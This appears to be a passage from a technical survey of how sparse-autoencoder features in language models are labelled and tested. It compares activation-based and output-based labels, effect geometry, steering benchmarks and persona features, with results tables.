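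Leaving a unit unnamed can be better than giving it a vague name. Someone who searches a catalogue for "deception" may find a wrongly labelled feature and steer with it, but they won't find a feature that has only a number.

### Describing a unit by its effect

Labels based on effects don't require a search for activating text. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to write them. One, called VocabProj, projects the unit's direction onto the model's vocabulary:

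1. Take the unit's direction $d$, which for an SAE feature is the decoder direction.
2. Apply the model's final normalization and multiply by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the model's last state into token scores: $w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$.
3. List the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
4. Have a language model, here GPT-4o mini, describe what the tokens have in common.

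This is the logit lens, which Arad and colleagues used for their input and output scores, and it leaves out everything that later layers do. The other method, TokenChange, includes the later layers because it runs the model:

1. Run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and record the score of every token in the vocabulary at every position.
2. Repeat the run with the unit's activation held at a high value.
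3. Average the change in each token's score over all positions and passages.
4. Give the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most to GPT-4o mini.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labelling every MLP feature of Gemma 2 2B from activating text takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange.

The researchers compared the methods with ordinary trigger labels, which describe top-activating examples, on two tests. In the trigger test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the effect test, the researchers steered the model with the labelled feature and with two random ones, producing three sets of twelve short texts. They chose steering strengths that changed the model's next-token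 predictions by a fixed amount, so that a feature wouldn't stand out just because it was unusually strong. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The table shows the percentage of labels that passed. The benchmark website Wizwand lists the Gemma scores under *Input-based feature description evaluation on Gemma-2 Residual SAE features* and *Output-based feature description evaluation on Gemma-2 Residual SAE features*.

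| Source of the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream: trigger test | Gemma: effect test | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP layers: trigger test | Llama: effect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6 | 49.2 | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 25.4 | 53.1 |
| One label written from all three kinds of data | 66.6 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| Three labels placed one after another | 57.7 | 66.9 | 39.1 | 55.5 |

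In Gemma, trigger labels predict triggers better than effect labels do, but predict effects less well. Lucky guesses narrow the gaps between the effect scores. Assuming the judge guessed whenever a label didn't help, trigger labels helped in about 24% of cases, VocabProj labels in 35% and the three labels together in 50%.

Effect labels aren't always a better guide to steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that these labels do best on the effect test for all models and feature types, but their results contain exceptions. In Llama's MLP layers, VocabProj is no better than activating text. In its residual stream, activating text scores 71.8%, VocabProj 64.2% and TokenChange 72%, according to Wizwand's *Output-based feature description evaluation on Llama Residual SAE features 3.1*.

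Combining the data raised the best Gemma score by about ten percentage points on each test. How the researchers combined it also mattered. In Llama's MLP layers, placing the three labels one after another lowered the trigger score from 56.4% to 39.1%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that the description's format caused the drop. Another possible reason is that nothing in the combined text showed which part described the trigger, so Gemini may have written sentences about the effect. Marking the two parts would avoid this problem.

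The researchers compared trigger and VocabProj labels for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features and complementary for 23, and they had no clear relation for 13. For the other 23, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the trigger label. In one example, the feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and promotes words about war. Together, the labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

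Effect labels can describe only what the model's vocabulary expresses, so they don't suit a feature that tracks a token's position. Another limitation is that Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't separate the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses.

An effect label can also help find text that activates a feature. The team took 1,850 Gemma features that were "dead", meaning that no text in Neuronpedia's sample activated them, and built about 1,600 prompts for each from its effect labels and tokens. At least one prompt activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. But a prompt with a single sampled token after the start marker activated 73% of the revived features, while sentences written from the labels activated only 12%. With so many attempts per feature, measuring how much the effect labels helped would require a comparison with random tokens.

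### Effects that change with the context

TokenChange averages over passages, so it would miss a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text, because such a feature promotes different words in different passages.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), which measures how much a feature's effect varies across contexts. In each of up to 64 contexts where the feature is active, the researchers run the model twice from the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, once with the feature and once without it. They then take the difference between the two runs' token scores. Using the reconstruction both times keeps the SAE's errors from being counted as effects of the feature.

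Each context gives one vector of score changes, and together these vectors form a cloud. After scaling each vector to length one, the researchers compute the average dot product between vectors from different contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

With four contexts, $C$ is 1 if removing the feature always changes the scores in the same direction. It is 0 if the four directions are perpendicular, as they roughly would be for a feature that copies four unrelated words. If two vectors point one way and two point the opposite way, $C$ is −1/3. Because a low value can have several causes, FEGA also checks whether the vectors lie along one line, form a few clusters or fit into a space with few dimensions.

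The researchers applied FEGA to three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared two groups of features. "Value-like" features carry stable information, such as the country a city is in. The researchers found these by searching for features that could change the country in the model's answer without changing other facts about the city. "Pointer-like" features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. The researchers looked for these in tasks such as copying a word, applying a rule about made-up words or translating, and kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples.

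The table adds up the results for the three SAEs, leaving out features with fewer than eight usable contexts. It counts a pointer-like feature once for each task in which it was selected.

| Shape of the cloud | Pointer-like (239) | Value-like (10,632) |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| A few dimensions | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19.1%) |
| Opposite directions or clusters | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
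| Diffuse | 74 (31.0%) | 2,589 (24.4%) |
| No category fitted | 159 (66.5%) | 5,960 (56.1%) |

Value-like features have an orderly effect much more often than pointer-like features do, but the effect usually involves several directions. Effects in a single direction are rare in both groups, and no rarer among pointer-like features. A list of promoted tokens is therefore probably incomplete as a description, even for a feature that stands for a fact.

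Feature selection may explain part of the difference. Pointer-like features had to be active on many examples with different answers, which favors features with varied effects. The value-like features came from questions about cities, which have a narrower set of relevant words. More than half of the features in each group fitted no category, and the study covers only one layer of one small model.

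A feature with a diffuse effect can still be important. In one SAE, removing nine pointer-like features together lowered the model's accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. The label for a pointer-like feature should name an operation, such as "promotes the word that followed this phrase earlier". To test the label, a researcher would write down the expected word for each prompt before removing the feature.

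### Whether wrong labels explain weak steering

If many labels are wrong about how features affect a model's output, SAE features might steer poorly because researchers pick the wrong features. This matters for interpreting results on AxBench, the steering benchmark that Arad and colleagues used. AxBench tests how well a method can bring a given concept into a model's answers while the model follows ordinary instructions. The score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, as in the study of 90 SAEs.

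The 2025 study that introduced AxBench found that simple baselines steered better than SAEs, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. The study used SAE features with existing Neuronpedia labels. In the rerun by Arad and colleagues, unselected features still averaged less than 0.4.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that these results did not do SAEs justice. They replaced labels written by a language model with supervised ones, based on tags that people had attached to posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They then scored every match between a feature and a tag by

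$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + k\,FP + FN}, \qquad k = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct predictions, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The setting $\pi_0 = 0.001$ makes false alarms expensive. For a tag on 1% of posts, each one counts about ten times as much as a miss. Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with too few posts and features with a low output score, and kept the best 50 matches.

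They tested these features in layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B with 20 instructions per match and 20 steering strengths, from 100 to 575. On several forums, the features steered about as well as AxBench's published results for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. Prompting was still better, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines".

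The study changed more than the labels. AxBench used one strength for all features, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen chose one for each. They also used sparser SAEs and steered only with the best matches. Their own comparisons help to separate these changes:

- Sparsity made little difference.
- Filtering by the output score brought only a modest improvement.
- The selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain comes from selecting better features.
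- For the concept rating alone, the new labels mostly closed the gap between steering and prompting, which suggests that the tags describe the features' effects well.

The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because LoRA's scores come from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, probably because they are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too.

The two studies also answer different questions. AxBench is more relevant to someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept, for which the SAE may have no good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen show that many features that match a human tag well also have the effect the tag suggests. Wrong labels and poor feature selection therefore partly explain why SAE steering is weak, but the results don't show that better labels would make SAEs competitive for an arbitrary concept.

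### Labelling assistant and persona features by steering

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues made steering part of the labelling procedure in *Many Are My Names* (August 2026). They looked for the features of Gemma 3 4B that distinguish its default assistant from the personas it plays and the characters in its stories. They collected 42,500 samples in which the model answered as itself, played one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog) or wrote a story.

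They recorded activations at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I". They then filtered out features that were active in too few samples and features that were about equally active in all settings. At the tokens between turns, a third filter removed features that stopped responding when the instruction was reworded. For example, a roleplay feature had to stay active when "You are" became "You're" or "Respond as". This is a simple version of the test that changes the wording but keeps the concept. In layer 17, the filters reduced 31,357 features to 225.

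Danilov and colleagues then steered with each remaining feature on twelve prompts, at plus and minus twice its highest recorded activation. They used a language model to compare each feature's 72 steered answers with 36 unsteered ones and describe the most consistent change. They kept a feature only if the change appeared in at least 10 of 12 answers in two or more of six groups, each covering one type of prompt and one direction of steering. They read the descriptions themselves and named each feature after its effect.

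Steering with a few features made the model drop the persona and answer as the assistant. For instance, amplifying feature 3274 in layer 9 made it describe what playing a persona would feel like instead of playing it. Steering might merely have disrupted the instruction to play the persona, so Danilov and colleagues steered with four such features in conversations where the persona had already replied. Three of them still made the model answer as the assistant.

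The activation statistics show why a label based only on the effect would be misleading. In layer 9, the features that bring out the assistant had 26% of their average activation in the assistant setting and 27% in stories, so the label "the model is speaking as the assistant" would be wrong about when they are active. By layer 22, the shares were 47% and 0%. The same label would fit better there, although this comparison is based on only two features.

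Danilov and colleagues wrote the labels after steering, so each label still needs a test on new prompts. The persona conversations provided that test for only a few features. They also deliberately used strong steering, and weaker steering would show whether a feature has the same effect within its normal range.

### Scoring features on detection and steering

*SAEScientist-Bench* tests how well an AI agent can find the feature that best fits a given concept, scoring the agent's choice on activation and steering. Its 20 tasks cover languages, document types such as earnings reports, and subjects such as medication doses. For each task, the agent searches 131,072 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agent can write up to 64 texts per request and see which features they activate, but it never sees the evaluation texts.

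The activation score measures how well the feature separates texts that express the concept from unrelated texts and close negatives, such as an English text about Portuguese. The steering score is

$$S = 25\,\max\big(0,\; T_f - \max(T_0, T_r)\big)$$

where $T_f$ is the average rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the steered answers express the concept, and $T_0$ and $T_r$ are the same ratings without steering and with a random direction of the same length. A feature scores above zero only if it beats both. A third score compares how strongly the feature ranks among all active features with the rank of a reference feature chosen by experts.

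| | Best agent score | Reference features |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |

The agents' features scored close to the reference features on activation, but little more than half as high on steering. *SAEScientist-Bench* presents this gap as a weakness in the agents' ability to find features with a causal effect. But the search tool showed only activations, so the agents couldn't test steering before submitting a feature. Some reference features also came from public steering presets, which people had presumably chosen because they steer well. The gap is therefore better evidence that activations predict steering poorly than that the agents reason badly about causes. Letting agents steer during the search would separate the two explanations.

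The steering score also doesn't measure damage to the text, which the benchmark reports separately. A feature could score well by filling every answer with Portuguese words, even if the answers no longer made sense.

### A record for one unit

These results don't all fit in a short phrase, but a record can keep them together. The example record below is for the Qwen feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied under the label "AI self-disclaimer".

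| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | SAE feature in the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B; the SAE was trained on the base model |
| Trigger | Answers in which the model reflects on its own nature, often opening with a disclaimer |
| Effect when suppressed | Fewer disclaimers: 72.9% of answers at −500 and 3.1% at −1000, compared with 87.5% without steering |
| Effect when amplified | Fewer disclaimers (34.4% at +500) and more contemplative wording; provisional, because only 12.5% of answers were intact |
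| Corpora | Qwen's own introspective answers; no test on other kinds of text |
| Strengths | −1000, −500, +500 and +1000; none between 0 and 500 in either direction |
| Failure of the old label | It predicted that disclaimers would remain at least as common under amplification |
| Next tests | Predict activations on held-out conversations; steer between −500 and +500; compare disclaimer rates with those under matched random directions |
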